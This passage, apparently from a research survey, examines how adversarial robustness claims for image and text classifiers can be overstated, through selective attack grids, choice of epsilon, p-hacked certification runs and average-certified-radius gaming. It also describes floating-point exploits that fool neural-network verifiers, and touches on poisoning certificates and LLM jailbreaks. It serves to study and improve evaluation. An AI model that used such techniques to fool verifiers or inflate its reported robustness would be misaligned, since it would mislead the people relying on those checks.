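*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to training neural networks. Some settings, such as the learning rate, vary continuously, so nobody can try every value. Bell and colleagues train networks at a sample of settings and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results at all other settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then choose the next settings to try so as to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible.

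In their first case study, Bell and colleagues tested a disputed claim that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains better networks than Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight. They compared the two on CIFAR-10 at 96 combinations of the learning rate and a small constant used only by Adam. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the highest rates. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the performance gap, so two teams could honestly reach opposite conclusions by using different rates. But each comparison gave both methods the same learning rate, whereas researchers normally tune each method separately. Bell and colleagues suggest that with a suitable learning rate, the choice of method may make little difference.

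In the second case study, Bell and colleagues tested whether networks trained with larger batches do worse on new images. They varied the batch size, learning rate, network design and dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all three designs kept their accuracy as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Bell and colleagues therefore dispute that large batches reduce accuracy. Their evidence is fairly thin, because 124 of the 224 training runs failed or did not fit the training images well enough to count, and no network learned anything useful on the third dataset. Their statistical test also favored a combined effect of learning rate and batch size by only about 1.7 to 1.

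Bell and colleagues explore the whole range of settings instead of searching for the best one, because they want to know whether a claim holds in general. That makes sense for comparing training methods, but testing a robustness claim requires finding the attack setting that does the most damage, even if it is unusual.

### Security curves

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) proposed measuring how much the performance of a classifier, such as a spam filter or fingerprint reader, would fall under potential attacks while it was still being designed. A security curve shows this fall by plotting accuracy against attack strength. For a spam filter, strength could be the number of words a spammer may change.

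Researchers can strengthen an attack on an image classifier by letting it change the image more or search longer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tested 16 defenses with 15 attacks, plots accuracy separately against epsilon, the limit on how much the image can change, and against the number of steps or queries.

An author can draw the whole epsilon curve from one run of an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to make the model misclassify each image. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 2, 3, 6, 9 and 15, on a scale of 0 to 255. At an epsilon of 4, the attack fails on three of the five images, so robust accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at 8 and zero at 15. PGD works with a fixed epsilon, but an author can still find the smallest change for each image by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness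 of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses this kind of search.

The curves also show the results of several earlier checks on attack strength. Accuracy should never rise with epsilon, should reach zero when epsilon is unlimited, and should level off as the number of attack steps grows. Readers can also check reported distances, whatever the shape of the curve. Carlini and colleagues note that the median MNIST digit is less than 9 away, in ℓ2 distance, from the most similar image of a different digit. A reported median distance to adversarial examples greater than 9 therefore means that something is wrong with the attack.

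### Defenses that swap places

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve of accuracy against epsilon instead of the accuracy at one epsilon. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert looked at 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one epsilon. They also attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained with different defenses. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

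| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four methods at an epsilon of 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three epsilons are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so an author could make adversarial training look like the best or the worst method just by choosing among them. But the figures come from PGD, and part of the change in ranking could reflect how well PGD works on each network.

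Testing at a few more epsilons doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of epsilons, there can be a dataset and two classifiers where one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and the other is more robust throughout the second. Plotting a full curve for each classifier would show where the curves cross. A full curve can also show that a defense was fitted to one epsilon. On MNIST, one method's curve changed slope at about the epsilon used in training, possibly because training had moved the model's errors just beyond that limit.

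*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) goes further and reduces each curve to a single score, the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks defenses over the whole range of epsilons. This prevents an author from picking a favorable epsilon, but it hides where the curves cross. For example, averaging the three columns in the table would put the robust loss first, with 42%, and adversarial training third, with 34%. Someone who needed protection only against changes of 1/255 would then choose the wrong method.

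### A worked grid

The numbers in this example are invented. An author tests a CIFAR-10 defense on 1,000 images at an epsilon of 8/255. The author runs three attacks, each with three step counts and two restart settings, for a total of 18 evaluations. The attacks are PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, PGD with a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score), and a random search that uses no gradients. Each cell gives the robust accuracy with one starting point, then with ten.

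| Attack (invented results) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 72%, 71% | 70%, 69% | 69%, 68% |
| PGD, margin loss | 66%, 62% | 55%, 49% | 44%, 38% |
| Random search | 74%, 73% | 67%, 64% | 52%, 47% |

A claim of 60% accuracy is false here, because one setting brought accuracy down to 38% and an attacker is free to use it. The median of the 18 results is 66.5%, and 12 of them are above 60%, which might look like fairly good support for the claim in a psychology multiverse.

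Even 38% overstates the worst-case robust accuracy, because different attacks break different images. The strongest margin-loss run leaves 380 images correctly classified. Suppose the random search breaks 50 of those, PGD with cross-entropy breaks another 20, and no other setting breaks any more. Then 310 images are still correctly classified under every setting, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 31%, less than half the median.

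An author could also raise the median accuracy by adding weak attacks. If the author adds six versions of a one-step attack that each leave 75% accuracy and break no new images, the median rises from 66.5% to 69%, while the worst-case accuracy stays at 31%. If the author instead adds one adaptive attack that leaves 12% accuracy, the median falls only to 66%, while the worst-case accuracy falls to 12% or less.

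The full table is still worth publishing because it shows readers where to look next, which the worst-case accuracy of 31% alone would not. For the same reason, Steegen and colleagues looked for the choices that mattered most. Accuracy under the margin loss was still falling at 1,000 steps, so more steps would probably bring the worst case below 31%. The cross-entropy attack hardly improved with 100 times as many steps, which suggests that the defense interferes with that loss in particular.

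### A multiverse of 576 attacks

Sheatsley and colleagues nearly ran a full multiverse, using 576 attacks they built by recombining known ones. They tested these attacks on seven datasets, including phishing websites, network traffic and malware, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They measured how much each attack changed its inputs and, in some comparisons, how much computing time it took.

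Like AttackBench, they combined the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget into one curve, which they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack, and ranked the attacks by how closely they followed it. No single attack could do better than this curve, but it is not the worst case for each input, because it takes the strongest single run and does not combine the images that different runs broke. In the invented grid, it would give an accuracy of 38% at an epsilon of 8/255.

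The rankings depended heavily on the context. In one comparison on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the alternative loss used in AutoAttack in 96% of paired comparisons on adversarially trained models, but in about half on ordinary models. An author who tunes an attack on an undefended model and reuses the settings could therefore test the defense with a poor attack.

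The best new attacks were not always much better than the old ones. Under ℓ∞, the best of 192 attacks needed a change of 0.22 to push accuracy on MNIST below 1%, compared with 0.24 for the best known attack and 0.29 for PGD, which ranked 49th. Ranking attacks this way can also understate their strength. Two known ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and FAB, cut accuracy sharply with tiny changes but ranked 136th and 137th because they never got it below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore prefer to compare whole curves.

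### Missing attacks and computing costs

All 576 attacks use the model's gradients. If a defense rounded pixel values, as in the earlier staircase example, they would all get a gradient of zero, and the defense would look robust across the whole grid. Sheatsley and colleagues note that an attacker could add the smooth substitute, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, as another component, but someone has to realize that attacking the defense requires it. Carlini and colleagues advise against publishing a "massive table" of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defense. They prefer a shorter table of varied attacks, each carefully tuned.

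A program can do some of this adapting. Sheatsley and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for a combination of basic attack, loss function and other components that works well against a particular defense. It doesn't have to run every combination, but it can only find attacks built from those components.

Every additional choice multiplies the computation needed for a full grid. Running 576 attacks for 1,000 steps on 10,000 images takes 5.76 billion steps, and one more component with three options would triple that. Varying the number of steps and restarts takes less computation. If the step size is fixed, a run with 1,000 steps and ten starting points includes the results for fewer steps and starts, as long as the author saves the intermediate results.

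Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of GPU time, at a cost of about $775, for experiments that varied at most four things at once. Their Gaussian process reduces the number of runs, but it estimates the untested settings by assuming that similar settings give similar results, so it could miss an isolated setting that breaks the defense. *Adversarial Frontiers* instead assembles sets of attacks for three query budgets, so an author with more computing power can get closer to the worst case.

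### Who chooses the grid?

An author who runs every setting in a grid can still leave settings out of the grid. Steegen and colleagues accept that any list of reasonable options is subjective. Bell and colleagues expect the same criticism, but argue that choosing a range for each setting is more principled than choosing a single value. A published range also lets critics see what is missing and add it. Bell and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole multiverse, which would stop an author from dropping settings after seeing the results. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) proposes gathering the options from many people, since a single team can selectively add or omit them.

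Social scientists also disagree about which specifications to throw out. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes a dispute in which Auspurg applied explicit rules to another team's 92,160 specifications and kept only 1,152. The team replied that people disagree about what counts as justified. Okubo proposes writing down the rival assumptions and reporting the results separately under each.

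One of his examples is whether union members earn more. When he pools all the specifications, the effect looks fragile, and one in five estimates is negative. But the specifications mix different assumptions about whether occupation influences union membership or the other way around. The data allow an estimate under six of the seven sets of assumptions, and under each of those six, union members earn significantly more.

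Results at different epsilons also measure different things, so an author should report them separately. Within one threat model, there is much less to dispute about which attacks belong in the grid. A bad specification in social science can push an estimate in either direction, but a badly designed attack only breaks few images, so an author can leave it in without harm. An author needs to remove only invalid attacks, such as one that exceeds epsilon or counts a correct answer as an error.

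The greater danger is a strong attack that nobody lists. AI agents might help by drawing up the grid of attack settings independently of the author. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had one agent list the choices behind a published result and another reject invalid options before seeing any estimates. A third agent ran the remaining specifications, and a fourth checked its work. Applied to ten papers in information systems, finance and economics, this method produced 1,755 estimates at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. In two papers, no valid specification preserved the published conclusion at the 5% level. The papers mostly did not mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions.

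In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents independently analyze the same stock market data, at a total cost of $1,558. The agents disagreed with one another, much as human researchers had in an earlier study, but they tried a narrower range of methods. After they saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, largely because they copied them. The study did not test any defenses against attacks, but it suggests that a group of agents like these might list every standard attack and still miss the unusual one that breaks a new defense.

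## Do mathematical certificates remove the choice of attack?

However many attacks an author lists, the list may not include the one that breaks the defense. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof about every allowed input at once, including inputs that no known attack would find. For a single image, it proves that no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. For the same model, images and threat model,

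certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose an attack breaks 45 of 100 images and a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, certifies 40 others. The remaining 15 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and a better verifier could raise the lower one. An author who reports certified accuracy has an incentive to put effort into the evaluation, because a weak verifier lowers the reported score, whereas a weak attack raises it.

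Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can be robust without being certifiable. It may be very hard to fool but too complicated for any verifier. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, a proof may guarantee that it stays wrong for every similar image, so certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

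### Bound propagation by hand

The simplest kind of proof is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that chooses between classes A and B:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs A if the margin, m, is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and m is 0.3, so the output is A. An attacker can change each of the two input values by up to 0.05.

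1. x₁ is between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ is between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. h₁ is therefore between 0.90 and 1.10, and h₂ is between 0.10 and 0.30.
3. m is at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10.

The margin stays positive, so the network answers A for every allowed input, and nobody had to search for an adversarial one.

If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which does not prove robustness. The network is still robust, because in this range m equals 2x₂ − 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.3, so m is at least 0.1. The interval bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7. The calculation can certify only changes below 0.075, although the network withstands changes of up to 0.15.

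This slack grows with each layer of a network. Stronger verifiers use tighter bounds and split hard problems into cases, but existing exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers therefore often train networks to be easy to verify, by adding the interval bound to the training loss.

Another family of proofs limits how quickly the network's class scores can change. If the scores can change by at most L times the ℓ2 change in the input, the answer is safe within a distance of

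(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 1.4, that distance is 0.49. Computing it takes a single run of the network, but the designer has to build every layer so that L is known and small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a classifier without looking inside it. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify many noisy copies of the image, and take the most common answer. This majority vote is a new, smoothed classifier. If the top class wins with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

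R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues show that a shift of size δ lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ) in the worst case. In the example, the probability is still at least 75% after a shift of 0.3, but it can fall to 50% after a shift of 0.64, where another class could win.

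Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it to calculate the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies fall in the top class, the lower limit is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64. If the author uses only 1,000 copies and 903 fall in that class, the limit is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks to 0.56.

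The guarantee applies to a vote over all possible noise, but a working system votes on a limited sample and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker within the certified radius may be able to make it abstain often, which would leave the user without an answer even though the certificate still holds.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report both limits for the same networks, which they trained with a mixture of adversarial examples and interval bounds. All limits are in ℓ∞.

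| Test | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

If the verifier is correct, no new attack can lower the 36.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by more than about a point, whereas correcting the attack on MimicDiffusion lowered its measured accuracy by 67 points.

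Training the network to be certifiable reduced its accuracy. Melis and colleagues also tested the ordinary adversarially trained network from which the certified one had learned. It correctly classified 73.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 42.0% under AutoAttack, both higher than the certified network's results. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues list the ordinary network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. The verifier's failure is not evidence that the network is fragile.

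The difference is larger for the best models of each kind. At the same norm and epsilon, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep 27% to 64% accuracy under attack and classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, for SortNet, a specially designed network that classifies 54.8% of unaltered images correctly. Someone choosing between SortNet and the 64% model has to weigh SortNet's guarantee against a higher accuracy that future attacks could reduce.

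### The choices that remain

A certificate makes the attack's algorithm, loss function, step size, and number of steps and restarts irrelevant. The norm and the radius still matter, but they are part of the stated threat model, where readers can see them.

Readers can easily misjudge the size of a certified change, though. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can allow a smaller change to each value in an image than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.031, even though 0.5 is the larger number. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image equally, the radius allows a shift of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, per value. On a standard ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it allows about a third of one brightness level. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at this radius, which is little evidence of robustness to an ℓ∞ change of 4/255.

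With smoothing, the author also chooses the noise level. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give these certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 0% |
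| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 6.0% |

Each noise level has the highest accuracy at some radius. Raising the noise stops helping once it obscures the image. In the simplified cases that *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyzes, certified radii first grow with the noise, then shrink to zero.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best noise level at each radius. This helps readers who know which radius they need, but the results then come from different classifiers. No single classifier in the table has both 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 6.0% at a radius of 2.

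The zeros in the table come from the number of samples. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies fall in one class, the lower limit for p is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 2.5σ. The author can also choose between two formulas. The one above uses only the top class's probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the other, which also uses the runner-up's probability and can certify an image whose top class gets less than half the votes. If the top class has 45%, the runner-up has 10% and σ is 0.5, the first formula gives no certificate and the second gives a radius of 0.29. The first formula makes it easier to guarantee an exact confidence level.

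The confidence level makes real p-hacking possible. At 99.9% confidence, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large. Suppose an author runs the procedure 100 times on each image with new noise and keeps the largest radius. The chance that at least one run gives an image too large a radius could then be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Unlike extra attacks, repeated certification runs need a correction for multiple testing.

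Certification is also so slow that authors test on a sample. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet, so the 95% interval around their 49% ImageNet result runs from about 45% to 53%. An author who certifies every twentieth CIFAR-10 image can start at any of the first twenty, and could pick the most favorable sample, just as in an attack evaluation.

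Finally, authors have to tune the training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers who train networks with interval bounds commonly tune them on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the results were always worse, though having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop. Tuning on the test images leaves the proofs for those images valid, but the certified accuracy overstates how well the network would do on new ones.

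Kaulen and colleagues also found that most papers don't explain how the networks were tuned, and that they report only one compromise between certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. When they searched 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark, older methods did much better than in their published results. One gained nearly 6% in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At 8/255, the methods performed fairly similarly, and progress had stalled. Authors who prove a defense's robustness can therefore still tune it well and compare it with poorly tuned rivals.

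### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarize a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues show that a useless classifier can score well on this measure.

Suppose half the test images are cats and half are dogs. One classifier always answers "cat". Another answers correctly on 90% of the noisy copies of each image. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the first classifier gets the maximum radius of 3.8 for every cat and zero for every dog, an average of 1.9. The second gets an average of about 1.3, although it classifies every image correctly after the vote.

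The ranking can also depend on the number of copies. In the same example, Sun and colleagues calculate averages of 0.565 for the useless classifier and 0.544 for the better one with 50 copies, 0.750 and 0.756 with 100, and 0.913 and 0.909 with 200. The lead changes twice even though the classifiers stay the same.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. To see whether researchers could exploit this, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to concentrate on easy images, partly by dropping hard ones during training. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers had a higher average certified radius than any earlier method they compared.

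At σ = 0.5, the average rose from 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images to 0.760. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. The higher average reflects a real gain at large radii but hides the loss on unaltered images. Of ten papers from major conferences that customized their models and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim only on this average. Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using it and report certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of p.

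### When the proof is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each calculation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used this difference to find adversarial examples for images that the verifier MIPVerify had declared safe.

They first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Around that point, the margin was smaller than the rounding errors, so they made random changes of about 0.0000002 until rounding made the network give the wrong answer. The successful images differed between processors and software, because each rounds differently.

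Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so their result doesn't suggest that many ordinary certificates are wrong. But an attacker may choose such images too. They also showed that someone who supplies the network can design its weights to make another verifier, CROWN, certify it wrongly. They propose that verifiers allow for the largest possible rounding error, or that developers use networks that calculate with whole numbers. Researchers were still adapting certificates to rounding in 2026, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

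Verifiers also make larger mistakes. Since 2020 their developers have compared them in an annual competition, in which each tool must either prove a property or find a counterexample. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that several tools contradicted one another. Tools did not yet have to supply their counterexamples, so the organizers counted a result as wrong if one tool disagreed with all the others, though they admitted that this tool might have been right.

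The next year's rules penalized the wrong tool in one case, according to a footnote in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). One tool wrongly reported that a property held and received no penalty. Another correctly reported that the property did not hold, but supplied its counterexample only after the competition, and was penalized.

False proofs are hard to detect because usually only a counterexample can expose them. If every property in a benchmark is true, a program that always answers "proved" without checking will look perfect. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) makes this point and reports that large errors are rare, but that few or none of the tools account correctly for rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*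 (2025) reports that one tool had 437 results that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Because that total includes both faults, it is not a count of false proofs. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Until then, attacks remain useful as a test of the verifier. One adversarial example inside a certified radius disproves the certificate. Jung and Szyller looked for such examples among their planted training images and found none, for either smoothing or a method based on interval bounds. But the planted images had much smaller certified radii, averaging 0.06 under smoothing compared with 0.45 for ordinary images. Certified accuracy at one radius would not show how weak the guarantee is for the most vulnerable images.

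### Small changes in simple norms

The most common objection to certificates is that real attackers do not limit themselves to changes that are small in a norm. The phishing attackers discussed earlier blurred, cropped and stretched company logos. Moving a logo a few pixels to the side hardly affects how it looks but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 is still true, but it does not cover such an attack.

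This objection applies equally to an attack evaluation at 8/255. A certificate at least settles whether a change within its bound can alter the model's prediction, whereas surviving PGD does not settle even that. The stronger objection is that a company would have to accept many more errors on ordinary images to protect against changes its attackers may never use. A certificate is therefore most useful where small changes are the actual danger, or as a check on how much an attack evaluation could be missing.

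### Certificates for language models

A certificate for text needs a different measure of change. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies text classifiers, counts replaced words. If the certified radius is 2, the classifier gives the same label after someone replaces any two words. The certificate does not cover adding or deleting a word, because the count is based on comparing the texts position by position.

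The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one word and should change the label, so a certificate that covers this replacement would guarantee a mistake. A paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, yet fall outside the certified radius. This problem is much worse for text than for images, because small pixel changes rarely alter what a picture shows.

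Other certificates cover random rewording. In *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), a certified prompt keeps its performance on all but a stated fraction of its altered versions, 10% in one test. Unmodified models could be certified only for some tasks and to a limited extent. As the title indicates, the guarantee is not meant to cover attacks. If up to 100 of 1,000 possible rewordings fail, a user who picks one at random has at most a 10% chance of failure, but an attacker can search for one that fails.

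A third kind of certificate covers tampering with training data. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the prediction with the most votes. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, the result is safe against k changed examples when V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1. For example, a result of 62 votes to 30 is safe against 15 changed examples.

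*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why this does not carry over directly to written answers. Each word influences all the words after it, and the ordinary certificate counts any different word as a failure, even in a harmless rephrasing. The paper's method certifies how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output, such as a wrong dose. It covers single words, phrases and conversations of several turns. It does not protect against cleverly written prompts, because its threat model assumes that the attacker changes the training data.

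For models that take both images and text, researchers have certified the component that processes images. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole process of following instructions and writing an answer is still an unsolved challenge, and current guarantees don't cover most attacks on safety.

A certificate against jailbreaks would need an exact definition of a harmful answer, and the judges researchers use already disagree about what counts as one. It would also need a set of allowed prompts, but someone attempting a jailbreak can write anything, so there is no original text to measure distance from. An author could certify a model against every prompt that differs from a known harmful request by at most three words, but would still be choosing the requests and the limit, and so could pick a narrow threat model instead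 of a weak attack.
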